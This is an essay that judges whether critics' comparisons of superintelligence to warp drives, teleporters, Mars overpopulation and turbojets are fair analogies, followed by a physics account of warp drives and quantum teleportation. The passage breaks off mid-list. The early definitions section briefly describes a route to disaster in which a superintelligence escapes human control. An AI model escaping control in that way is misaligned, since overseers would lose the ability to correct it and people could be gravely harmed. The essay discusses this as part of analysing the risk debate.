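# Comparing AI Risk to Warp Drives and Teleporters: When the Analogy Is Fair

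## What the comparison says and the terms needed to judge it

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015) likened fears of runaway AI to watching car engines become more efficient and concluding that warp drives, the faster-than-light engines of science fiction, must be next. Other critics of predictions about superintelligent AI have compared it to teleporters or crowded cities on Mars. These are all speculative technologies, meaning that people have described them but nobody has built one or yet knows how to. The critics think superintelligence belongs on the same list and deserves about the same amount of worry. To judge this analogy, one has to know which prediction the critic is denying and why nobody has built a warp drive.

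### AGI, superintelligence and AI risk

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. The cost matters because a machine that needed a million dollars of computing to do an hour of bookkeeping would be a scientific achievement but too expensive to replace bookkeepers. Apart from the cost condition, the definition is close to that of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who spoke of a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this isn't general, since it leaves out physical tasks such as walking. That seems a fair complaint about the word "general", though a system that could do all of an engineer's thinking could presumably help design a body for itself that walks.

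Hendrycks and colleagues define the term differently in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems from 0 to 100 percent using the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. Others use the term without defining it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists.

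Part of the confusion comes from treating a system's generality and its intelligence as the same thing. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that they are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google therefore told Musser that AGI arrived years ago with language models. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who adopted the term early on, finds that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster. The two men may not disagree much about what the machines can do.

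Superintelligence, often called ASI (artificial superintelligence), is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the word, defined it in nearly the same way, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", according to Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a higher bar, requiring a system more capable than large organizations of humans. None of these definitions requires the machine to be conscious, to want anything, or to break the laws of nature. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines abilities that would look near-magical today but assumes that physics, economics and the limits of computation still constrain the machine. A critic who compares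 superintelligence to a technology that breaks the laws of nature therefore has to show that superintelligence would break them too.

AI risk here means the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently take control from humanity. This is narrower than everyday usage, which also covers biased software and lost jobs, but wider than the robot rebellion of the films. Nielsen describes two routes to disaster. In one, a superintelligence escapes human control. In the other, it does as people ask, and some of those people, such as a doomsday cult, ask for a weapon that could end civilization. He thinks many people find the first route implausible and then wrongly dismiss the whole risk. A comparison that makes the first route look like pulp fiction may not count against the second.

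### Four claims a critic might be denying

Four claims tend to travel together in this debate, and a critic can aim the warp-drive comparison at any of them:

1. Feasibility: people can build superintelligence.
2. Timing: they will build it soon.
3. Danger: if they build it, it could drive humanity extinct or take control for good.
4. Preparation: work on that danger is useful now.

Someone can accept some of these four claims and reject others. If superintelligence is impossible, the other three hardly matter, so feasibility is the most useful claim for a critic to refute and probably the hardest. The danger claim is conditional, so someone can accept it while thinking that the condition won't be met for centuries. The preparation claim differs from the others because it is about what people should do with their time. It depends on the other three claims, how long the work takes, and what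 else the same people might be doing. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had this last consideration in mind when he called talk of superintelligence "irresponsibly distracting", as quoted in Undark.

If the comparison with warp drives is right about timing and superintelligence is a hundred years away, the claim that it will come soon is false. The claim that it would be dangerous could still be true, because a machine able to overpower humanity would be just as dangerous if it arrived late. Nielsen tells people who think superintelligence is many decades away that they may be right, but that the basic concern remains for whenever it does arrive. Robert Hart, who wrote the Undark article, similarly complains that Bostrom's critics stress how unlikely a breakthrough is, even though Bostrom expressly says in his preface that he is not arguing that one is near.

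Conversely, someone might compare superintelligence to the pocket calculator, which outperforms every human at arithmetic and has never endangered anyone. If sound, that comparison would count against danger but not against feasibility or timing. It might even slightly support those two, since calculators exist.

### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy starts from a familiar case, the source, and reaches a conclusion about a disputed case, the target. It has this form:

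- The source has features A and B, and it has outcome C.
- The target has features A and B.
- So the target probably has outcome C.

Here warp drives are the source and superintelligence is the target. A might be "familiar from science fiction", B "nobody knows how to build one", and C "did not arrive when enthusiasts hoped". The premises can all be true and the conclusion false, but the same holds for most reasoning about the future. The bigger problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains, is that good and bad arguments share this form, and nobody has found a general rule for telling them apart.

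Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy. John Stuart Mill proposed something like this in the nineteenth century, when he suggested that if two things share nine of their ten known properties, the probability that they share any further property is nine in ten. But there is no settled way to count properties, and the person making the argument chooses which ones to list. Some similarities are also irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do the same.

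A better test is whether the shared features produced the outcome in the source. The philosopher Paul Bartha, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, divides the evaluation of an analogy into two steps. The first is to state how the shared features are connected to the outcome in the source. The second is to check whether the target differs in any way that would break that connection.

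Suppose, for example, that Ana sells her seven-year-old hatchback for $8,000, and her neighbour Tom wonders what his own would fetch. His is the same make and year, with about the same mileage, and neither car has been in an accident. He can reasonably expect about $8,000, because buyers base their offers on these things. Both owners also play the cello, but that similarity doesn't help predict the price. If Tom's car had been in a serious crash, that one difference would outweigh many similarities.

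Now suppose that Ana's old engine later fails, and Tom wonders whether his will fail too. Colour may have affected the price a little, but it is irrelevant to this question. How often each owner changed the oil now matters a great deal, though a buyer might never have learned it. The two cars are as alike as before, but Tom is asking about a different outcome, so he has to check different features. For the same reason, a critic of AI predictions has to make the case separately for each of the four claims. Whatever kept warp drives from arriving might be a reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive soon without being any reason to think it would be harmless.

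A technology's familiarity from science fiction is a weak reason to doubt that it will be built, because a novelist who describes a machine does not stop an engineer from building it. "Nobody knows how to build one" is a better reason, because that kind of ignorance does hold a technology up. But it could mean that the technology is physically impossible, or only that engineers lack one idea that somebody could have next year. The critic needs to say which obstacle held up warp drives and then show that superintelligence faces it too.

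For the test, good evidence that the features and the outcome go together can substitute for a full account of the cause. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, wanted every good analogy to rest on a known causal link, but that requirement would have ruled out some excellent reasoning. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including its crooked path and sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so he predicted that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no mechanism connecting the twelve properties to the thirteenth, but the pattern was strong, and he proposed an experiment to check the prediction.

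Sometimes a similarity counts against the conclusion. Some scientists have argued that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. This argument is stronger for the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than for present-day Mars, even though present-day Mars is more like Antarctica, because cold makes life less likely.

The strength of the conclusion also matters. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might have inhabitants. Susan Stebbing, writing in the 1930s, found this suggestive because it claimed so little. Mill had been harsher, arguing that people knew so little about the planets that a few likenesses could hardly count. Similarly, the claim that superintelligence might turn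 out like warp drives is easy to defend, and probably few people would deny it, but the claim that it will, and that we should therefore ignore it, needs much more support.

### One case and many cases

A critic who points to warp drives offers one case, and forecasters generally prefer to have many. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster groups with a new case to estimate its chances. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. If 30 of 100 comparable bridges ran over budget, the base rate of overruns is 30 percent. A forecaster who relies on a record like this takes the outside view, while one who relies on the details of the case itself, such as the plan for a new bridge and the soil under it, takes the inside view.

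The last two terms come from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the strategy researcher Dan Lovallo. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), they argued that decision makers tend to see each problem as unique and neglect past statistics, so their forecasts are too optimistic. Lovallo later said, in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, that they "really screwed up" the name "outside view" because people take it to mean an outsider's opinion. They meant statistical data, which an insider can also collect.

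The two views can give very different estimates. Collins recounts in *The outside view* that Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school textbook. Based on their progress, the members guessed that they would need about two years. One of them knew how similar teams had fared but had not thought to use that knowledge. When Kahneman asked him, he said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight. The two-year guess was the inside view. The similar teams were the reference class, and their base rate of failure was about 40 percent.

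An analogy is a reference class with one member, so its base rate can only be 0 or 100 percent, and hardly anyone should believe either. Whoever picks the case also picks the answer, since warp drives give 0 percent and aeroplanes give 100. Larger classes allow answers in between, but they still involve a choice. As Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it.

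Some evidence suggests that the number of cases matters in practice. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, studied private-equity investment decisions and found that a reference class of analogies performed better than a few analogies already familiar to the decision maker. They also forecast film revenues. In the McKinsey interview, Lovallo describes rating each new film's similarity to 40 earlier ones and adding the usual data, such as budget. He says the resulting forecasts were off by 25 percent on average. The head of a film studio told him that the studio's own forecasts, based on one or at most two earlier films, were typically off by 100 percent. Films suit this method well because studios release many of them and the revenues are known within months.

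A single case is sometimes enough to predict the next one. A chemist who melts one pure sample of a compound can be fairly sure how the next will behave, because chemists know that purity and pressure matter and can control both. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright defends such inferences from one careful experiment, provided the background knowledge is secure. Arguments by analogy seldom meet that condition. Kenny Easwaran, reviewing Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, observes that people typically turn to analogy in fields they don't yet understand well enough for stronger kinds of argument, and superintelligence is surely one of those. So a critic who relies on warp drives alone has to explain what has held back their development and why the same thing would hold back AI. A critic who can't explain that needs a longer list of technologies, including some that were successfully developed.

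## The comparisons critics have made

Most of the critics who made these comparisons gave reasons for them, but people tend to repeat only the one-liner. The reasons show which claim each critic was denying.

### Better engines and faster horses

Brooks made the warp-drive comparison on Edge, a website where scientists and writers answered one question a year. The 2015 question was what they thought about machines that think, and nearly 200 people replied, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with smarter-than-human AI.) The invitation mentioned Bostrom's superintelligence and Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race, so Brooks was responding to recent fears about AI.

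Brooks thinks the problem starts with words such as "think" and "intelligence". The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called these suitcase words, because people pack many meanings into them. Brooks distinguishes a machine's performance on a single task from the general competence of a person who could do the same task. The same word can describe both, so people who see a machine perform a task assume it has the competence too. By 2015, for example, dozens of chess programs that ran on a laptop had higher rankings than any human had achieved. But their output couldn't explain why a move was good, except that it left the opponent with worse options, and a student could learn from them only by playing against them.

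His other example was a program that had correctly labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can label the photograph also knows how a baby is put together. The program might also have labelled a collage of baby parts as a baby, and it would not have helped a robot pick the baby up or change its diaper.

Written out, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems have become much better at particular tasks.
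2. Improvement at particular tasks doesn't bring machines close to general competence, just as more efficient combustion engines don't bring anyone close to a warp drive.
3. So recent progress is no reason to expect runaway AI soon.

Brooks's argument is about timing. He complained that people overestimate what machines can do now and "in the next few decades", and for that reason alone he called fears of AI conquering humans "not even remotely well grounded". The essay doesn't suggest that a machine with full human competence would be harmless or impossible to build. Brooks compared two leaps of reasoning, one from engines to warp drives and the other from labelled photographs to runaway AI, although the usual retelling likens superintelligence itself to a warp drive. Someone could agree that both leaps are bad and still think superintelligence is possible.

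Brooks seems too confident in the comparison, given his own history of the field. The photograph program relied on deep learning, an update of a thirty-year-old method called backpropagation. Brooks recalls that many researchers had been sure backpropagation had no future. They were wrong, though he says it wouldn't have been surprising if they had been right. He also admits that nobody knew how hard the next steps would be, or whether the approach would hit a dead end. That uncertainty is reasonable for a young research programme, but it doesn't fit the comparison, because nobody is unsure whether a better carburettor will lead to a warp drive.

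The novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow has made the same kind of comparison with a different example. In a July 2020 column for the science fiction magazine Locus, which he quotes in *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results* (2020), he wrote that he could no more see a path from machine learning to general AI than from "continuous improvements in horse-breeding" to an internal combustion engine. (The engine is the goal here, not the starting point as it was for Brooks.) Doctorow argues that machine learning finds correlations but not their causes. A doorbell camera that has learned which shapes go with faces, for example, will sometimes detect a face in melting snow. General AI would need comprehension, which he argues no amount of improvement in statistics will produce.

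Doctorow's second comparison is better than the one about horses because he identifies the obstacle. Long before anyone built a combustion engine, people understood pistons and knew that gases expand. A superb blacksmith could have hammered out something close to a working piston. But the engine needed more precise parts than hammering could reliably produce, so it would have stayed unreliable until someone switched to casting and machining. Doctorow thinks the equivalent obstacle in machine learning is its lack of causal understanding.

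Even if he is right about that, the comparison counts only against reaching general AI by one method. Inventors built engines without relying on advances in horse breeding. The comparison leaves open whether another method would work for general AI, and how soon someone might find it.

Doctorow made the argument again in April 2026 in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), which he wrote after sharing a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who warns of catastrophe. He said that current techniques, though impressive, won't lead to intelligence, and likened Bengio's case for precautions to Pascal's wager on the existence of God. He also asked how many trillions of dollars companies would have to spend before the believers admitted that they had lost. That is a good question, but Doctorow doesn't say what a machine would have to do for him to admit that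 he was wrong.

His book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* followed in June and contains the line "no horse is going to foal a locomotive". *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*, a review, points out that the passage is about whether a word-guessing program could become conscious, and that a machine doesn't have to be conscious to pursue a badly chosen goal or help someone dangerous. The 2020 essay has the same weakness. It starts with general AI and ends by calling it wishful thinking that consciousness will emerge from statistical inference.

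Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, also thinks the industry is taking the wrong approach. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he sees large language models as essentially a dead end. He wants systems that learn from video, audio and other sensory data to predict the results of their own actions, and he has founded a company to pursue a new approach. In his view, then, "no route from here" applies to language models but not to his own work.

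### Crowded Mars and uninvented jets

Andrew Ng conceded much more to the people he meant to reassure. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and in 2015 he was running research at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He imagined that hundreds of years from now people might have colonised Mars and be dying of pollution there, and that someone might ask how he could fail to care about them. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

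The interviewer asked Ng whether he expected sentient AI within 40 years. Ng didn't answer directly, but he said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He pointed to machine translation systems, which had been trained on nearly all the parallel Chinese and English text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of it.

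Ng repeated the comparison on March 9, 2016, at a technology conference in San Francisco, the day after a Google program won at the board game Go. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) has the version people usually quote: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Ng added that he didn't mind others forming committees to study the question but didn't want to sit on one. He was more concerned about jobs, which he expected AI to start replacing within a couple of years.

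His reasoning was roughly this:

1. Overpopulation on Mars could one day be a terrible problem, but it is hundreds of years away and nobody can usefully work on it now.
2. Evil AI could one day be a terrible problem too, but it is probably just as far away.
3. So nobody can usefully work on it now.

Ng's conclusion about preparation depends on a premise about timing. He accepts, or at least doesn't contest, that superintelligence is feasible, and he allows that it might be dangerous. The weak point is his assumption that work on a problem is unproductive because the problem is far off. Mars has no cities to study, but a researcher in 2015 could at least study the AI systems of that year, whether or not that would have helped. Ng was also talking specifically about software that turns evil, not about people misusing software that obeys them.

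In 2023 Ng publicly asked to hear the case that AI could cause human extinction. He didn't retract the comparison when he asked, but the request suggests that he no longer found the subject too remote to discuss.

LeCun used aircraft to make a similar point. On June 13, 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told reporters in Paris that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930, "How are you going to make a turbojet safe?" Nobody had invented the turbojet in 1930 or human-level AI in 2023. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quotes the remark and reports LeCun's view that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people.

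Kahn (2023), who heard LeCun in person, gives more of the context in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*. LeCun, whose father was an aeronautical engineer, asked who in 1930 could have imagined crossing an ocean safely at near the speed of sound with a couple of hundred other people. He thought his worried colleagues lacked imagination and were picturing a superintelligent version of today's language models. He agreed that today's models were unsafe but expected developers to abandon them almost completely within a few years.

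There are two arguments here. The first is that nobody can work out how to make a machine safe before knowing how it works, which is a reason against preparing in advance. The second is that turbojets became extremely reliable once engineers had built and tested them, so AI probably will too, which is a reason to doubt that it is dangerous. LeCun expected developers to test new systems in sandboxes (closed computer environments) before giving them any real power. The second argument holds only if AI's early failures, like those of jets, are small enough for engineers to survive and learn from.

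Turbojets are also an odd choice for making a technology sound remote. Someone who started worrying about them in 1930 would have been nine years early, since the first jet aircraft flew in 1939.

In October 2023 LeCun changed the date of his comparison and applied it to regulation. According to a Financial Times report reposted by Today in the Markets, he compared regulating leading AI models to regulating jet airlines in 1925. Gizmodo reports that he also likened such regulation to governments hindering the early internet. An argument against regulation may not apply to safety research. Someone could think 1925 was far too early to write rules for jet airlines but a good year to study how metal cracks.

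Unlike most critics, LeCun said when worrying about extinction would be timely. He called the debate premature until somebody had a design for a system that could "rival a cat" at learning. The next year, an OpenAI researcher left the company, warning of an urgent need to learn to control AI much smarter than people. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* recounts LeCun's reply that the field first needed a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat.

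A cat is a sensible benchmark for how well AI learns about the physical world, but less so for how dangerous it is. In a 2026 speech at a United Nations event, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), LeCun observed that AI can pass the bar exam, solve mathematical problems and write code, but that there are still no domestic robots. He didn't expect human-level AI within two or three years. But a system that learned less well than a cat might still be able to break into a bank's computers.

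### Trees, turkeys and dishwashers

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, used several kinds of comparison. His essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*, published in Aeon in 2016, opens with a dark room. Someone who walks in might panic about monsters, or might turn on the light and avoid the furniture. The room is the future of AI, the monsters are ultraintelligent machines and the furniture is the ordinary harm that digital technology does. His example of ordinary harm was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to praise Hitler within 16 hours. He wrote that Tay had worked no better than kitchen paper, absorbing whatever people spilled on it. He also wrote that climbing a tree is not a small step towards the Moon, which is much the same point Brooks made with his comparison to engines.

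He had made the argument a year earlier in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), using a joke borrowed from The Economist. The average American turkey weighed 6 kilograms in 1929 and more than twice that by 2014, so if the trend continued, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000. He aimed the joke at people who extrapolate from the steady growth of computing power, since growth that looks exponential at first often levels off. The joke shows that a trend line alone proves little. But we understand the limits on a turkey much better than the limits on a computer, and we need to know those limits to predict where a trend will stop.

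Floridi wrote that true AI is "not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible". His reason was that nobody knows how to begin engineering it, partly because people understand so little about their own brains. He accepted that humanity would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but said the same would be true if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared.

His argument assumes that engineers have to understand intelligence before they can build it. Backpropagation fits that assumption poorly. As Brooks mentions, researchers knew all along that brains don't work that way, yet it worked far better than most of them expected.

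Elsewhere Floridi argued that computers are not the kind of thing that could be intelligent. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, he wrote that the chess computer Deep Blue and the quiz computer Watson had no understanding or consciousness, and less intelligence than a mouse. In the 2015 essay, he used the example of a dishwasher, which can do a task better than a person at the sink without thinking better.

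Others have gone further. David Gelernter, a computer scientist who also wrote for Edge, claimed that computers and minds "live in different universes, like pumpkins and Puccini", in a passage that MIRI reproduces. A 2024 post on Oxford University Press's blog called it a category mistake to attribute thought to programs, and argued that no amount of computing power could turn code into intelligence. If these writers are right, superintelligence is a conceptual confusion rather than a distant or difficult goal.

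But a dishwasher cleans dishes without understanding them. A machine that outperformed the best scientists and generals could be just as dangerous if it understood nothing, in Gelernter's sense. So his objection can be right about the mind without making dangerous AI any less feasible. To use it against AI risk, a critic would have to identify some task that a machine must do to threaten anyone and could never do without real understanding.

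### Four kinds of comparison

Critics have been comparing superintelligence to four kinds of thing.

| Kind | What the critic is claiming | Examples | Claim it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | The laws of nature forbid it | Teleporters, time machines, and warp drives if taken literally | Feasibility |
| No route from here | Present methods won't get there, however much they improve | Brooks's engines, Doctorow's horses, Floridi's tree | Timing, and feasibility by present methods |
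| Too early | Nobody can usefully work on it yet | Ng's Mars, LeCun's jets | Preparation |
| Wrong sort of thing | Computers are not candidates for intelligence at all | Gelernter's pumpkins, Floridi's dishwasher | Feasibility, if superintelligence requires real thought |

The first kind of comparison has the fewest well-known defenders. Brooks made the famous faster-than-light comparison, to warp drive, but he used it to make a point about routes. The teleporter and time-machine versions appear to have no prominent author. Ng, LeCun and Floridi all accepted that very intelligent machines might exist one day. So a person who says "superintelligence is like teleportation", and means that physics rules it out, is making a stronger claim than the critics they might want to cite.

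The table also has no row for danger. An unbuilt technology has no safety record, so it is hard to use it as evidence that another technology would be safe. LeCun could use jets as evidence only because somebody eventually built them. Critics who argue that AI is harmless usually compare it to something familiar. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called the fears a "moral panic" like earlier ones about video games and the bicycle, Fortune (2023) reported. At the United Nations event, LeCun likened restricting access to AI for security reasons to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century, according to Belshaw's transcript. Three years earlier, he had compared AI to a machine that nobody had invented. The printing press was already in use when people tried to control it, so the later comparison can't support the view that it is too early to think about the risks.

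## What physics allows: warp drives, teleporters and thinking machines

Critics who cite warp drives or teleporters as examples of the impossible are relying on physics, and physicists have studied both since the early 1990s. Faster-than-light travel in a warp bubble seems to require a kind of matter that nobody knows how to gather. The known laws may permit a slower-than-light warp drive, but it would need something like a rocket to push it. Physicists already teleport quantum states in laboratories, but this doesn't move any object from one place to another.

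### How a warp drive would work

In special relativity, Einstein's theory of space and time without gravity, nothing can travel faster than light. In general relativity, his later theory of gravity, this rule holds only locally, so nothing can overtake a light ray passing right beside it. But space can stretch, and the theory sets no limit on how fast the distance between two faraway objects can grow.

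Alcubierre (1994), in *The warp drive*, took his idea from the early universe. Cosmologists think it went through a burst of rapid expansion called inflation, when the distance between two observers could grow much faster than the speed of light even though neither was moving through space. If expansion can carry a traveller away from one place at any speed, contraction can carry the traveller towards another. He described a journey between two stars:

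1. A spaceship leaves the first star on ordinary rockets and stops some distance away, so that the next step won't disturb the star.
2. A bubble of distorted spacetime forms around the ship. Space contracts ahead of the bubble and expands behind it, which carries the ship forward.
3. The bubble speeds up until it is halfway there, then slows down.
4. It comes to rest near the second star and disappears, and the ship finishes the trip on its rockets.

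The crew would feel no acceleration inside the bubble. If the stars are a distance D apart and the bubble accelerates at a rate a, the trip takes about 2√(D/a), measured by the ship's clock or by clocks at home. Nothing in the geometry limits a, so the trip can be arbitrarily short.

Physicists describe the shape of a spacetime with a metric, a formula for the separation between two nearby events. Alcubierre's metric is

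ds² = −dt² + (dx − v f(r) dt)² + dy² + dz²

Here ds² is the separation between two events that differ by a small time dt and small distances dx, dy and dz, in units that make the speed of light equal to 1. The bubble travels in the x direction at speed v, and r is the distance from its centre. The function f(r) sets the bubble's shape. It equals 1 inside the bubble and falls to 0 outside, and the bubble's wall is the region where it falls.

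Far from the bubble, f is 0, so v drops out and the formula describes ordinary flat spacetime. At the centre, f is 1, and a ship carried by the bubble covers a distance dx = v dt. The bracket is then zero, leaving ds² = −dt², so the ship's clock agrees with the clocks at home even if v is ten times the speed of light. The ship still never overtakes a light ray beside it, because the bubble carries the light along too.

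### Why it needs negative energy

General relativity links the shape of spacetime to the matter and energy in it. Alcubierre chose the shape he wanted and then calculated what would have to produce it. For an observer drifting freely through the bubble, the energy density comes out as

−(1/8π) × (v²ρ²/4r²) × (df/dr)²

where ρ is the distance from the line of travel and df/dr is how steeply f changes. Everything after the minus sign is a square or a ratio of squares, so the energy density can never be positive. It is zero where f is constant, which covers the inside of the bubble and the space far outside. In the wall it is negative, and most of the negative energy lies in a ring around the ship. A slower bubble needs less of it, because of the v², but any moving bubble needs some.

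Ordinary matter has positive energy, which physicists express as a set of energy conditions. The weak energy condition requires every observer, however they move, to measure an energy density of zero or more. The null energy condition sets a similar requirement along the paths of light rays. It is less strict, so a spacetime that violates it also violates the weak condition. Neither condition is a law of nature. As Alcubierre pointed out, quantum theory permits negative energy in special circumstances, such as the Casimir effect between two metal plates placed very close together.

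Pfenning and Ford (1997), in *The unphysical nature of "Warp Drive"*, applied quantum inequalities to the warp bubble. Under these rules, a greater density of negative energy can last only for a shorter time. They found that the wall of a bubble moving at the speed of light could be no more than about a hundred Planck lengths thick. A Planck length is about twenty orders of magnitude smaller than a proton. A thinner wall needs more negative energy, because f has to fall from 1 to 0 over a shorter distance and the energy depends on the square of the slope. For a bubble with a radius of 100 metres, they calculated a total negative energy about ten orders of magnitude greater than the mass of the visible universe.

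A bubble wall one metre thick would break the quantum rules but would need only about a quarter of the Sun's mass. A later design stayed within the rules and needed about one solar mass, according to *Introducing Physical Warp Drives* (Bobrick and Martire, 2021). The design's bubble is about as small as a proton on the outside but roomy on the inside, and it works only if general relativity holds at that scale, which nobody has tested. Because these estimates differ so much, the total amount of energy is probably not the best reason for doubt. The requirement for negative energy has been much harder to remove.

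A faster-than-light bubble has other problems. *General formalism, classification, and demystification of the current warp-drive spacetimes* (Barzegar, Buchert and Vigneron, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the crew could not create or control such a bubble on demand. It also cites a calculation that radiation would build up at the front and probably destroy the bubble. Alcubierre suspected that a similar construction would permit travel into the past.

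### Attempts to avoid the negative energy

By early 2021 three groups, including Bobrick and Martire, had argued that a warp drive might need little or no negative energy. In *Generic warp drives violate the null energy condition*, Santiago, Schuster and Visser (2021) replied that the three groups had checked too few observers, only those who drift along with the flow of space. Energy density depends on who measures it, and an observer who crosses the warp drive's wall at high speed may measure a negative value where a drifting observer measures a positive one.

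Santiago and colleagues then proved that every physically reasonable warp drive in the framework the three groups had used violates the weak condition. Under some plausible extra assumptions, these drives also violate the null condition. The framework assumes that space at any one moment is flat and that drifting clocks keep time with distant ones, so the proof may not apply to a design that bends space or slows clocks.

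Bobrick and Martire had also argued that any warp drive is a shell of material coasting at constant velocity, so it needs propulsion like any other vehicle. They thought the shell could be made of ordinary matter if it stayed below the speed of light.

Fuchs, Helmerich and colleagues (2024), in *Constant Velocity Physical Warp Drive Solution*, designed such a shell on a computer, with an inner radius of 10 metres, an outer radius of 20 metres and 2.365 times the mass of Jupiter. They tested the energy conditions for a sample of observers moving in many directions and at several speeds, and found no violation. They also simulated light pulses crossing the shell in opposite directions. The travel times differed by 7.6 nanoseconds, while an ordinary shell of the same mass gave no difference, so the design does something unusual to spacetime. But it moves at a constant speed, and they had no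 workable way to accelerate it, because ejecting matter backwards would use far too much of it.

Even this modest design is disputed. Barzegar and colleagues list 37 errors in the warp-drive literature, including one in the first step of this construction. Fuchs and colleagues begin with a hollow shell of constant density whose pressure is positive and equal in all directions. According to Barzegar and colleagues, Einstein's equations would make the pressure at the shell's inner edge negative. Fuchs and colleagues treated that shell as a first guess, though, and recalculated the stresses after smoothing it. The objection may therefore not invalidate the final design, but it makes the result less secure.

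Other recent results have mostly gone against warp drives. In *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes*, Le (2026) replaced sampling observers with an algebraic test that covers every observer at once. Four well-known designs all violated the null condition in their walls. In one of them, the usual check with a single kind of observer missed about 73 percent of the weak condition violations, which supports the complaint by Santiago and colleagues. *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives* (2025) rejects another positive-energy claim, for a drive that was supposed to go faster than light.

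Le also worked on propulsion. *Radiative steering of warp shells* (2026) describes slower-than-light shells that satisfy the energy conditions and steer by emitting light unevenly and recoiling from it. Such a shell is essentially a hollow rocket. The mass left after a manoeuvre is at most e^(−3L) of the original, where L measures the total change in velocity (at low speeds, L is the change as a fraction of the speed of light). A shell that starts at rest would therefore use up at least about 81 percent of its mass to reach half the speed of light, and stopping again would leave less than 4 percent of the original. The passengers would also need a push to keep up with the shell, which they would not need in Alcubierre's design.

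In *Intrinsic spatial-strain shortcuts in general relativity* (October 2026), Lobo analysed a fixed corridor instead of a moving bubble. Distances along the corridor shrink while distances across it stretch, so light arrives sooner than it would through flat space. Lobo proved that every such corridor of finite size violates the null condition somewhere.

This does not strictly prove that faster-than-light warp drives are impossible, because the energy conditions are not laws and the theorems rest on assumptions. Le mentions one faster-than-light design that satisfies the weak condition, though it uses thin membranes that extend without limit. Still, the need for negative energy is a specific obstacle that three decades of attempts have not removed, and nobody has suggested that a thinking machine would face it.

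### What quantum teleportation moves

Teleporters look like a similar case, but the physics is quite different. In 1993 Charles Bennett and five colleagues published a procedure for teleporting a quantum state, which is the full physical description of something very small, such as the polarization of a photon. The simplest case is a qubit, whose state is written

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩

The numbers α and β determine the chances of getting 0 or 1 when someone measures it. Suppose that Alice has a particle in an unknown state and wants Bob, who is far away, to have a particle in exactly that state. She can't measure hers and phone him with the answer, because a measurement gives only a 0 or a 1 and disturbs the state. She can't copy it either, since quantum theory forbids copying an unknown state. The procedure gets round both problems:

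1. Alice and Bob prepare two entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked more closely than those of any everyday objects could be. Each of them takes one.
2. Alice makes a joint measurement on her half of the pair and the particle she wants to teleport. There are four possible results, all equally likely, and they tell her nothing about α or β.
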